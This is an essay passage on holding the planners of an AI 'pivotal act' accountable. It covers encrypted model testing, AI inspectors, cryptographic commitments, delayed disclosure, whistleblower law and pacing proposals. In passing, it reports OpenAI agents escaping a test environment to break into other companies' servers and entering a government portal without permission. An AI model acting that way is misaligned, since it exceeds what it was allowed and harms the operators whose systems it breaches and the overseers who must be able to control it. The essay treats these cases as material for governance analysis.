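A similar check on an AI model could run in secure hardware, meaning a processor that encrypts its working memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The laboratory and the reviewers would first agree on a test program. The laboratory would then supply its model and the reviewers their questions, both encrypted. The processor would produce a signed statement identifying the exact program it was running, and each side would check this statement before releasing its decryption key. The program would run the test, report only the agreed result, such as "96 of 100 passed", and erase everything else. The reviewers would never hold the model, and the laboratory could not train it to pass the questions because it would never see them.

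OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has demonstrated the procedure with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute. The demonstration used a small, old model and harmless questions in place of real secrets. The result is only as trustworthy as the processor, and people with physical access to such processors have broken their protections.

Cryptography can replace some of that trust. A laboratory can publish a digital fingerprint of its model and then prove mathematically that the model with that fingerprint produced a given answer, without revealing the model. But these proofs are slow to produce. Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang (2024) reported in *zkLLM* that proving a single run of a 13-billion-parameter model took just under 15 minutes. A thorough test of a leading model, which is far larger, would need thousands of runs.

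The fingerprint is useful in either case because it changes if planners retrain the model after the review, so reviewers can tell that the old result no longer applies. They could require a matching fingerprint on the day of the operation.

Test scores are easy to define in advance, but many questions about a plan require reading and judgement. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography* (Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proposes using an AI model as a go-between for such questions. Both sides would choose the model and agree on its instructions. It would read the secret documents inside a sealed system, give only the kind of answer they had agreed on and, unlike a human inspector, keep no memory of what it read.

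An inspector that answers one yes-or-no question reveals at most one bit of information. Twenty answers could distinguish among about a million possibilities, enough to pick out one data centre from a long list. The two sides would therefore need to fix the questions in advance and limit their number.

An automated inspector could help an innocent project that looks suspicious. In the earlier model of a rival's decision, the rival attacked a project with no plan because it estimated the chance of a plan at 0.25, above its threshold of 0.2. Suppose the inspector never raises a false alarm but misses 10% of real plans. If it reports finding no plan, the rival's estimate falls to about 0.03. Even an inspector that missed half of all plans would lower the estimate to 0.14, which is below the threshold, so the rival would hold back.

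A project with a plan would want to refuse the inspection. Once projects without one routinely accepted, refusing would look like admitting to a plan, so technology that protects a plan's contents could make its existence harder to hide. The planners might instead offer to answer a narrower question, such as whether their targets include any military computers. If the answer was no, a rival would expect to lose less, but would also know that there were targets.

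Both sides would have to trust the inspector. Anthropic's August Risk Report includes Claude's review of the company's risk assessment. That review may catch errors, but it is unlikely to satisfy a rival, since Anthropic trained Claude. Anthropic would be no more likely to accept a model its rival had trained. The two sides might use two models and accept an answer only if both gave it, but models trained on much of the same text could miss the same problems.

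The inspector can also judge only the files it receives. If six executives kept their real purpose out of every document, an honest inspector would report that it had found no plan. An oversight body would therefore still need its power to question employees.

Even with complete files, someone has to decide what to ask. An automated inspector could confirm that a list of targets contained no hospitals. But if one target were a data centre that stored a hospital's patient records, the correct answer would depend on what the question's writers meant by "hospital". If they meant to protect patients, they would have to specify how many patients' care the planners could put at risk, and the inspector could not choose that number for them.

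## Does disclosure after the act hold anyone to account?

Planners who can't let the public judge an intervention in advance could promise delayed disclosure, publishing what they did and why once they no longer need secrecy. If they know everyone will eventually read their reasoning, they have reason to be careful from the start. Accountability usually comes after a decision anyway, but whoever judges the planners must still be able to impose consequences after disclosure, and a successful pivotal act could take that power away.

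### From 48 hours to 75 years

One of the fastest American disclosure rules could apply to a pivotal act. The U.S. Code requires the secretary of defense to notify the congressional defense committees in writing within 48 hours after a sensitive military cyber operation. This includes an attack on a country the United States is not openly fighting that carries at least a medium risk of side effects or political retaliation. If the armed forces disabled a foreign government's data centres, they would probably have to report it. But the notice goes to legislators, not the public, and an act completed in a day would be irreversible before the notice was due. Covert actions are exempt because they have their own reporting rule.

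The public waits much longer. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) still governs classified information, and it sets several deadlines:

| What starts the clock | Who learns | When |
|---|---|---|
| A sensitive military cyber operation | Defense committees in Congress | Within 48 hours afterwards |
| An official classifies a document | The public, in principle | After 10 years by default, or up to 25 if it is more sensitive |
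| A record of lasting historical value turns 25 | The public | At the end of that year, unless one of nine exemptions applies |
| An exempted record turns 50 | The public | At the end of that year, with exceptions mainly for human sources and the design of weapons of mass destruction |
| A record still exempt turns 75 | The public | At the end of that year, unless a review panel approves a further exemption |

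The nine exemptions include information that would impair the use of state-of-the-art technology in an American weapon or seriously harm relations with a foreign government. Officials could plausibly cite both for a pivotal act. The order also forbids classifying anything to conceal lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but nobody can enforce that ban in court. Members of the public can ask for a particular document and appeal if an agency refuses. ISOO, the office that oversees the classification system, reported in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) that the appeals panel had more than 1,200 cases waiting in August 2026, more than half of them because an agency had missed a deadline.

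These deadlines do not bind a company that acts on its own. Australian officials said that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a government health statistics portal without permission. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying the company took "way too long to inform the Government". The planners of a pivotal act would have much more to hide than OpenAI did.

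Even governments with deadlines for disclosure can delay it until it has no consequences. In August 1953 the American and British intelligence services organised a coup against Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddeq. According to the National Security Archive (2017), a research group that campaigns for declassification, *The Saturday Evening Post* described the coup in detail the following year, but neither government would acknowledge its part for decades. In 1989 the State Department published its official documents on the period and left out the CIA's role. Byrne, in *History Meets Politics*, calls the omission deliberate and says the resulting scandal led the department to promise another volume.

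That volume, the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1952–1954, Iran, 1951–1954*, came out in June 2017, nearly 64 years after the coup, when the leading American planners were dead. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the CIA's original cables on the operation no longer exist and appear to have been destroyed long ago. The volume's editors still describe the 1989 collection as a reliable account of American mediation in Iran's oil dispute with Britain. They may well be right, but the collection could still mislead people about what happened because of what it left out.

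### The Smyth Report

The managers of the Manhattan Project explained themselves far sooner. On 12 August 1945, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima and three after Nagasaki, the US government published a history of the project by Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist who had worked on it. Smyth had begun preparing it in the spring of 1944, when nobody knew whether the bomb would work or whether the government would ever release the report.

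In the preface to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, Smyth (1945) wrote that citizens are ultimately responsible for national policy and need information to exercise that responsibility wisely. In the closing chapter, *Chapter XIII. General Summary* (1945), he admitted that military security had given Congress and the people no chance to debate the questions the bomb raised. He called those questions political and social, and said the people should decide them through their representatives. Smyth wrote this before the bombing, but by the time anyone outside the project could read it, Truman had already decided the most urgent question, whether to use the bomb.

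In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"*, Smyth recalled in 1962 that people who wanted openness and people who wanted secrecy both supported publishing the report. Those who wanted secrecy knew that thousands of former employees would soon be talking, and hoped that an official account would limit what they could say. In the foreword, General Groves warned that anyone who disclosed more without permission could face severe penalties under the Espionage Act.

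The Smyth Report explained the basic physics of fission and described in general terms how the project had produced its uranium and plutonium, but it left out implosion and most of the chemistry and metallurgy. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) notes that it gave only two paragraphs to the Hanford plutonium works, which had used a fifth of the project's resources. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* argues that this emphasis on physics is why people still think of the bomb mainly as the work of physicists. The first official account of a secret act can shape what people believe about the act for a long time, even if every statement in the account is true.

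One of the rules for deciding what to release allowed Smyth to include a fact if a group of fifteen scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory. A similar rule for AI would need constant revision, because a small team with a good AI model can now discover much more in a year.

The reviewers also removed material that had little to do with building a bomb. Smyth's draft included a critical comment on the choice of Los Alamos as a site. He wanted the early draft to record that people held such opinions, though he expected the reviewers to delete the comment, and they did. The published report also did not mention the Franck Report, which became public only in 1946.

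The disclosure gave the public some influence over what the government did next with the bomb. Smyth believed that without it Americans could hardly have held the debate that led Congress to put a civilian commission in charge of atomic energy in 1946. But no court, committee or commission made anyone answer for the decision to bomb two cities. In a Gallup poll in August 1945, 85% of Americans approved of the bombings.

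Publication also helped the Soviet Union, which printed about 30,000 copies of a Russian translation. For the second American edition, Groves removed a sentence hinting that by-products of fission could slow or stop a reactor. Soviet translators compared the two editions and noticed the omission, which drew their attention to the problem. Still, Smyth thought that neither his report nor espionage had mattered much compared with Hiroshima, which showed everyone that a bomb was possible. A successful pivotal act would likewise reveal a good deal, and its planners could publish their reasons without explaining their methods.

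### Who could punish success?

A simple model, with invented numbers, shows when the prospect of later judgement should restrain planners who have done wrong. Their expected sanction is

d × f × S

where d is the chance that the truth emerges, f is the chance that the forum still has power over them by then, and S is the penalty. Suppose d is 0.8, f is 0.9 and S is 10. The expected sanction is 7.2, so planners who stand to gain less than that from a wrongful act should decide against it. A successful pivotal act might leave its planners with the only powerful AI in the world. If f falls to 0.1 as a result, the expected sanction is 0.8.

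| Situation | d | f | S | Expected sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum keeps its power | 0.8 | 0.9 | 10 | 7.2 |
| Success puts the planners beyond control | 0.8 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.8 |
| The same, with certain disclosure | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 1.0 |
| The same, and a grateful public accepts a light penalty | 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Forum keeps its power but learns the truth after 25 years | 0.8 | 0.25 | 10 | 2.0 |

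The last row assumes a 5% chance in each year of delay that the planners die or otherwise escape judgement, which reduces f from 0.9 to about 0.25. That figure may be too high, because prosecutors have only five years to bring charges for most federal crimes, and automatic declassification usually comes two decades after that deadline.

Better records and stricter deadlines raise d, but this achieves little when f is low, as the third row shows. Raising the penalty isn't realistic, because S would have to be 90 to restore the original deterrent. That leaves f, which someone has to protect before the act. For example, a law could put the computers that run the AI under the control of people who don't answer to the planners.

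In the model, planners face an expected sanction of 7.2 if the act fails, because the forum keeps its power, and 0.8 if it succeeds. With a 70% chance of success, the average is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 7.2, or about 2.7. With a 90% chance, it is about 1.4. Planners can therefore protect themselves by making their victory more complete, perhaps by disabling more rivals than necessary or keeping control of the AI for longer. Delayed disclosure is thus weakest as a check on the acts that most need one, and it could make some of them worse by giving planners this incentive.

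Judges and legislators are reluctant to punish officials even after ordinary secret operations. After the arms sales to Iran became public in 1986, prosecutors charged fourteen people and won eleven convictions. Appeals courts overturned two, and in 1992 President George H. W. Bush, who had been vice president during the sales, pardoned six people involved. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that former presidents have at least presumptive immunity from prosecution for their official acts. A president who ordered a pivotal act would therefore have some protection from prosecution whether or not the act succeeded.

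After a success, gratitude would make punishment even less likely. The planners would say that everyone was alive because of them, and nobody could easily prove otherwise, since there would be no catastrophe to see whether the act had prevented one or had been unnecessary. Investigators could examine the AI projects that a pivotal act had stopped, as inspectors searched Iraq after the invasion, but only if the planners had left copies of the code and records intact. Anyone who wants to judge such an act later should insist beforehand that these be preserved.

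Fear could have the same effect. Legislators might hesitate to question people who had just shown that they could disable any computer system in the world, including the legislature's own.

The model leaves out conscience and reputation. Some planners may care a great deal about how historians will judge them, and historians can criticize them without having any power over them. But planners who are sure they are saving the world will expect historians to praise them, so reputation restrains them least when they are confident but wrong.

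### A fingerprint of the plan

Planners who know that the public will read their records can rewrite them first. A cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope, prevents this. It relies on a hash function, a procedure that turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, commonly 64 characters long. Changing one comma in the text produces a completely different fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from its fingerprint or to find a second text with the same fingerprint.

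The planners would write out their plan and their reasons, add a long random number at the end, and compute the fingerprint of the whole. They would publish only the fingerprint, somewhere they could not later alter, such as a printed newspaper. After the act they would release the text and the random number. Anyone could then recompute the fingerprint and check that it matched the published one.

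The random number stops people from guessing the text. Without it, a rival who knew everything except the date of the act could compute the fingerprint for each of the next 365 days and see which matched. A random number of ordinary length has more than 10³⁸ possible values, so the rival would have to try all of them for each date.

A published fingerprint commits planners to a document only if they can't produce a different document with the same fingerprint. In 2007 the cryptographers Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger published a fingerprint that supposedly committed them to a prediction of who would win the next American presidential election. They had actually prepared twelve documents, each naming a different winner, and used a flaw in MD5, an older hash function, to give them all the same fingerprint. They could then have revealed whichever document matched the result.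 Modern hash functions have no known flaw of this kind, but the planners of a pivotal act would probably have an AI that was better at mathematics than anyone outside, and they might be the first to find one. They could ease suspicion that they had by using several unrelated hash functions and leaving sealed paper copies with people who don't trust them.

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a system of this type for American courts, which often order electronic surveillance in secret. As New Electronics' *Holding law enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance* explains, a judge who issued a secret order would post a commitment to it on a public ledger. If the court later released the order, the public could confirm that it was the complete original. If the court decided against release, the public could see that it had refused.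 MIT News reported that the team was looking into a prototype with particular federal judges.

*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, an earlier paper by two members of that team, Shafi Goldwasser and Sunoo Park, proposed combining commitments with zero-knowledge proofs. An agency could then prove that its sealed records obeyed a rule without revealing the records or even the rule. Planners might use this method to prove that an oversight body had signed every order in their files.

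Commitments could settle disputes like the one between Pelosi and the CIA over her 2002 briefing. If the agency had published a fingerprint of its paper on the day of the briefing, and Pelosi had confirmed that it matched the copy she read, either could later have proved what the paper contained.

Like an automated inspector, a commitment covers only what the planners wrote down, so it can't prove that the record was complete. It also can't show that the reasons in a document are sincere or that its facts are correct. Planners could also write several justifications, publish a fingerprint of each, and later reveal the one that suited events best. A numbered public ledger would expose this, since everyone could see how many documents were never revealed.

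Planners might refuse to open the envelope. They could guard against this in advance by splitting the key among five trustees, any three of whom could open the envelope together. That would raise d considerably. But it would also let three trustees reveal the plan early, and it would not change f.

If a laboratory suddenly published its first fingerprint, rivals would also wonder what it had decided, which would raise q in the earlier model of a rival's decision. If every large AI company routinely published a fingerprint of its internal records each night, no single one would attract attention. Companies would also be committing themselves to their records before they knew which ones would be embarrassing, which would make it much harder to alter them later without being caught. Regulators could require this now without anyone admitting to a plan.

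### Revealing one step at a time

Planners could also disclose in stages. A pivotal act built out of bounded tasks has natural stopping points, so they could reveal each step before beginning the next. The forum would still have power at most of these points, which avoids the main weakness of disclosing only at the end.

Consider an invented plan with five steps. A rival starts out believing there is a 10% chance that the company has a decisive plan. It thinks that the first disclosure is 1.5 times as likely from a company with such a plan as from one without, the second 3 times, the third 4 times and the fourth 20 times. Its suspicion then grows as follows:

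| Step the company discloses | Rival's belief that there is a decisive plan | Could a forum still stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A survey of the world's AI data centres and their suppliers | 14% | Yes, but it looks like market research |
| 2. Software that can disable the machines in them | 33% | Yes, but firms build such tools to test their own security |
| 3. A successful trial on the company's own machines | 67% | Yes |
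| 4. Copies of the software inside other people's data centres | 98% | Only before the company activates them |
| 5. Activation | 100% | No |

The forum and the rival read the same announcements. If the rival attacks once its suspicion passes 20%, as in the starting case of the earlier model, it attacks after the second disclosure. A regulator would probably need more evidence than that to halt work that seemed lawful. If it waited until a decisive plan seemed more likely than not, it would act after the third disclosure, when the attack had begun. If fear of retaliation raised the rival's threshold to 60%, both would respond to the third disclosure, and the outcome would depend on which of them acted faster.

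Planners could also do all the innocent-looking work first and then rush through the last steps within hours, leaving the forum no time to react to the announcement. A compulsory pause between steps would prevent that. If each of the four pauses lasted 30 days, they would add up to 120 days, which is longer than the three-month lead at the low end of Yudkowsky's estimate. Week-long pauses would take only 28 days in total, but the forum would have only a week to understand each step.

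Stating the purpose at the start instead would let the forum assess every step properly, but a public statement would raise the rival's belief to 100% on the first day. So public disclosure in stages works only for a plan that could succeed even if rivals knew about it. A confidential oversight body could learn the purpose at once and approve each step in turn, while the company published a fingerprint of whatever the body saw. Rivals would learn little from the fingerprints, and people could later use them to check what the overseers had known at each point.

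### Disclosure the planners don't control

Someone may reveal the plan before the planners are ready. In the model of expected sanctions, an early leak is valuable because it comes while f is still high, when a court could issue an order, employees could refuse to work, and a government could cut the power to the building. But the same leak could give rivals all the information they need to attack.

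Sagar's book *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) argues that unauthorised disclosure is the most effective check on the abuse of state secrets, but still an unsatisfactory one. Judges usually lack the expertise to second-guess officials who claim that disclosure would be dangerous. Legislators can oversee secret programmes, but a president can withhold information from them, and the public has to trust oversight it can't see. A leaker gets around these obstacles. However, leakers may act from ambition, spite or party loyalty, and readers can't judge the motives of an anonymous leaker and see only the documents that the leaker and the newspaper have chosen.

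Sagar therefore sets demanding conditions for a justified leak. It should reveal real wrongdoing, rest on clear and convincing evidence, and not do disproportionate harm to public safety. Leakers should disclose no more than necessary and identify themselves so that others can examine their motives. Sagar accepts that few people will meet the last condition, because officials can punish anyone who gives their name.

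A pivotal act would make several of these conditions hard to meet. Breaking into other companies' computers is a crime, so a leaker who knew the purpose could easily establish wrongdoing. But an engineer who had worked on one bounded task might have only a suspicion, well short of clear and convincing evidence. And if the leaker was wrong about the plan, exposing it could cause the catastrophe the plan was meant to prevent. Telling a public authority in confidence is much less dangerous than telling a newspaper, which is a good reason to make confidential reporting safe.

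California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. These employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep the people who use it informed. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

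The protection fits a pivotal act poorly. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer who wrote part of the attack software might not qualify. The definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so planners who directed their AI closely could argue that their attack had such oversight. The definition also excludes lawful federal government activity. An older California law would often apply where this one does not, because it protects any employee who reports a suspected crime to the authorities. Neither law protects an employee who goes to the press, and neither names outside evaluators such as METR among the people an employee may tell.

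A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed why the last omission matters. In July the company had revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR investigated and published a report in late August. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR.

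The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) gives the researchers' account. Korbak reported being told in a meeting, with nothing in writing, that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR. Korbak replied that talking to METR was the job, and believed the real reason was months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni was accused of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and denied leaking intellectual property. On 8 October the three wrote to the company's Safety and Security Committee that OpenAI's statements about their dismissals might frighten their former colleagues into silence.

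OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces, it described a breach of trust beyond what the letter had mentioned. It did not specify the breach and said it generally keeps employment matters private. It also denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

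Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company may have good legal reasons not to publish its evidence against a former employee, but it would cite the same reasons if it had no evidence. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, but thezvi similarly argues in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that it would have expressed support whether or not it meant it. He thinks only signals that require some sacrifice, or are otherwise credible, could convince employees that speaking to outsiders is safe.

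Other employees will respond to what they think happened, regardless of who is right. Suppose that each person who knows of a wrongful plan has a 10% chance of reporting it, and that a dismissal elsewhere in the company cuts this to 3%. If 300 people know, someone will almost certainly report the plan in either case, but if only six know, the chance that anyone does falls from 47% to 17%. Fear of dismissal would therefore most help small groups, which are the most likely to plan a pivotal act in secret.

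The three researchers also asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A written rule could name the organisations employees may approach and the kinds of information they may share. The company could then punish leaks without alarming other employees, and an employee who had followed the rule could prove it.

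## Could the same end be pursued openly?

A pivotal act depends on surprise because people who see it coming can stop it. If governments and companies could remove the same danger through steps they announced in advance, they would not have to choose between secrecy and accountability. But announced steps give opponents time to resist, and many supporters of pivotal acts expect those opponents to win.

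### Outcomes, acts and processes

Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, distinguishes a pivotal outcome, which is a change that moves humanity off a dangerous path, from the way people reach it. The outcome comes from a pivotal act if one actor brings it about alone, and from a pivotal process if many institutions each contribute to it.

His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet is much harder to hack and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters is ready to disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. A company that built this network and imposed it on everyone would be carrying out a pivotal act. If one firm designed the emitters and each government installed them on its own territory, the same network would result from a pivotal process.

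Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that nothing weak enough to be safe could stop every other AGI project. He concludes that no single institution should try to stop them all. A shared process can proceed piece by piece instead of changing the whole world at once. He admits the coordination would be very difficult and doesn't predict that humanity will manage it.

Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening than burning chips only because it was vague. He said somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world, and asked what violence Critch envisioned against countries that refused. Another commenter suspected that the emitters would need explosive warheads, which would make them much like missiles. A false alarm about a rogue AI running in Russia could look like an attack.

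Sharing the work therefore does not remove the coercion. If forty countries install the network and one refuses, the forty still have to decide what to do about the holdout. But they would have debated the network publicly before building it, and the holdout could have argued its case while the others could still change their minds.

### Harm before any act

Critch objects to pivotal acts mainly because of how others react while a laboratory prepares one. If a laboratory intends to burn everyone else's chips, other laboratories fear that it will destroy the world by mistake, so they hurry to reach AGI first, perhaps to carry out pivotal acts of their own. Governments become alarmed too. Agreements to slow down become harder to reach, because few people want to accept limits alongside a company that plans to disarm them.

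The laboratory also has to hire people who are willing to violate other companies' property and other countries' borders. Critch points out that its chief executive would have reason to be nervous about them, because an employee with a different idea of the greater good might leave with the AI on a thumb drive and use it against the company.

Secrecy only partly prevents suspicion, because a laboratory whose leaders have written about pivotal acts will arouse it anyway. Secrecy also doesn't change the kind of people the plan attracts, and it means fewer outsiders can notice if one of them becomes dangerous.

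### Would acting alone be likelier to work?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objected that Critch had listed the problems with acting alone without comparing them with the problems of acting together. He thought a group that aimed to act alone would be at least a hundred times as likely to succeed, even after allowing for how others reacted.

Critch had suggested that a company could demonstrate alarming AI abilities to influential outsiders, who would then help to regulate AI. Wentworth asked why this should work when demonstrations of dangerous viruses had not led to a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more infectious or more deadly in order to study them. People know what plagues are like, and no giant industry depends on that research. The dangers of AI are harder to see, and there is far more money in it.

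Governments have done a little more about viruses than the comparison suggests. The United States paused federal funding for some of these experiments from 2014 to 2017, and President Trump ordered a new pause in May 2025. But neither pause bound other countries, so Wentworth's point mostly stands. One participant in the debate thought governments might take AI more seriously than viruses because an AI might be able to overthrow them. Another replied that COVID-19 had also severely strained governments.

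Critch answered that Wentworth was judging the act apart from the preparation it requires, and that nobody could build a project capable of it without causing fear along the way. Wentworth said he had already allowed for that and still thought the difference was enormous.

A rough calculation shows where they differ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that open cooperation has a 40% chance of preventing a catastrophe, but only 20% if a laboratory is preparing to act alone. The preparations are worthwhile only if the act has more than a 25% chance of success, since 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4. If cooperation has only a 1% chance and the preparations halve it, the act needs only about a 0.5% chance. Someone as pessimistic about governments as Wentworth can therefore accept that preparations damage cooperation and still favour them, because cooperation is so unlikely to succeed anyway. The calculation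 treats a failed act as harmless. If failure could start a war or release an uncontrolled AI, the act would need a higher chance of success.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about empirical questions, such as how strongly rivals would react to signs of a plan, how likely governments are to cooperate, and whether a small group could carry out the intervention safely. Experience with other technologies provides weak evidence on the first two. But no empirical evidence could show that a small group has the right to decide for everyone.

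Another participant distinguished two meanings of "safer". Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, American regulators held back tests that might have been faulty. This made the tests less likely to cause harm, but the lack of testing did more harm. A rule against pivotal acts could likewise make careful laboratories less dangerous while leaving everyone exposed to a careless one. This is a serious objection to a rule that only forbids, so an open route must include some way of stopping the careless laboratory.

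### Power that nobody sought

One commenter proposed a compromise: nobody should found a company to carry out a pivotal act, but a group that happened to have an AI able to stop every competitor should perhaps use it. By then, the group would have learned that others were also close to AGI and that regulation had failed to stop its own project. The commenter didn't think this norm would speed up the race, because well-meaning groups would be content for another to act first, and bad people would ignore the norm anyway.

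The proposal assumes that groups can recognise each other as well-meaning, but American and Chinese laboratories probably could not. Under the proposal, rivals would also see every leading laboratory as a possible attacker, whatever it intended at the time. The commenter asked whether groups would be systematically biased in weighing the danger of their own AI against the danger of waiting. The unilateralist's curse suggests that they would at least act too often.

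A group that had never planned for such power would also have to improvise. Another participant thought disaster was much more likely if people rushed to act at the last minute than if they had spent decades thinking about it. But a laboratory that prepares for the opportunity starts to cause the fear that Critch describes. Publicly discussing what anyone should do in that position avoids part of this problem, because people can think through the decision without building the means to carry it out.

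### What companies could disclose

Kokotajlo's proposals for the AI Futures Project begin with a promise. The heads of AI companies would say publicly that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical, and that they wouldn't do it. Voluntary commitments and government rules would then make the promise hard to break unnoticed:

- Once a company's models reached certain benchmark scores, it would publish its best internal results on every capability of interest.
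- At least 10,000 outside researchers would be able to use every model the company was still using internally, under heavy monitoring, to look for flaws and study alignment.
- The company would publish its argument that it was not endangering the public, keep it up to date and invite comments.
- Employees could criticise that argument on social media without asking the company to approve their posts.

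The researchers would send questions to a model on the company's own computers, so they would never have its weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run a copy. Some might still try distillation, training a new model to imitate an existing one's answers. If one researcher in a thousand did this for a competitor, the company would have ten to catch. Monitoring could detect large-scale copying, but it would also let the company see what its critics were investigating.

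Kokotajlo expects project leaders and officials to exaggerate the downsides of openness. He thinks China will probably already know most of what openness would reveal, and he adds that a safety argument doesn't help anyone build AI faster. That second point is less convincing if a detailed safety argument has to explain how the company trained the model.

These measures would make it hard to prepare a pivotal act unnoticed and would expose a reckless project to criticism, but they would not stop the project if its leaders ignored that criticism.

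### Pacing the frontier

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among those who signed the statement, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories were asking for preparation, not an immediate slowdown, as thezvi explains in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

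A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed its agents' break-ins at Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman felt this breach "viscerally" and that OpenAI paused its training. He later said that companies might have to pace development to give society time to prepare for new capabilities. The breach was an unplanned version of the demonstration Critch had in mind.

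*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, describes what pacing could involve. Governments would identify thresholds beyond which automated AI research was likely to pose severe risks. Companies that crossed one would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. The recommendations include faster work on ways for parties who distrust each other to verify an agreement. Fist and colleagues aren't certain that the benefits of pacing would outweigh its drawbacks, but they argue that it can't be done well without preparation.

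Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build it. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) sets out his five rules:

| Rule | What it would require |
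|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as of releasing it |
| Mandatory testing | Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the most advanced models |
| Evaluators inside companies | Outsiders get access similar to that of employees |
| Waiting period | Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones |
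| Limits tied to safeguards | The authorities can block training or use if a model's abilities pass set limits and its safeguards have not kept up |

Anthropic has started to follow some of these rules voluntarily. It plans to try a 14-day wait, much shorter than the one Amodei wants in law. It also postponed the first stage of training its next advanced model from November to January, to improve alignment and protect the model's weights.

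A government with the power to block AI training could do openly, within its own country, much of what a pivotal act would do by force. It wouldn't need surprise, because it could send inspectors or get a court order. Companies could challenge its decisions, and voters could change the law. If a regulator blocked the wrong project, the company could start again, whereas the victims of a pivotal act might never recover.

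Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want much more. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that they have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. Supporters of a pivotal act might agree that a pause is infeasible and doubt that a slowdown would be enough.

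### Do the rules protect the leaders?

When Amodei made earlier proposals in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, made that accusation in September, in a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI led everyone else and could slow down without permission, and accused them of wanting to suspend competition law so they could form a cartel. He also said METR, the organisation Amodei had named as a suitable evaluator, was too closely connected with Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent.

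Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) explains how safety rules could protect large companies. An audit costs roughly the same for any company. A $10 million audit, for example, would take 0.02% of a large company's $50 billion revenue but half of a startup's $20 million. The article also criticizes Amodei's September essay for omitting liability for harmful products, which would cost Anthropic more as its products did more. His November proposal partly addresses this by keeping companies liable for harm even if they follow the new rules, according to InfoCom.

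Sacks is right that two companies could slow down tomorrow, but they might not gain much time. According to the same Townhall article, the best openly available models are about four months behind the leaders. If only the leaders stopped, others could catch up in about that time, perhaps with less care. This is a good reason for a rule that binds every frontier developer, but it does not show that the rule must be expensive for small companies. Legislators could exempt developers with nothing near the frontier, pay for audits from public funds, and let someone other than the companies choose the auditors.

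Rules can benefit Anthropic and still be necessary. A pivotal act would entrench a large company far more than any licensing law, since the company would have disabled its competitors. People who fear a cartel therefore have more reason to object to a pivotal act than to licensing.

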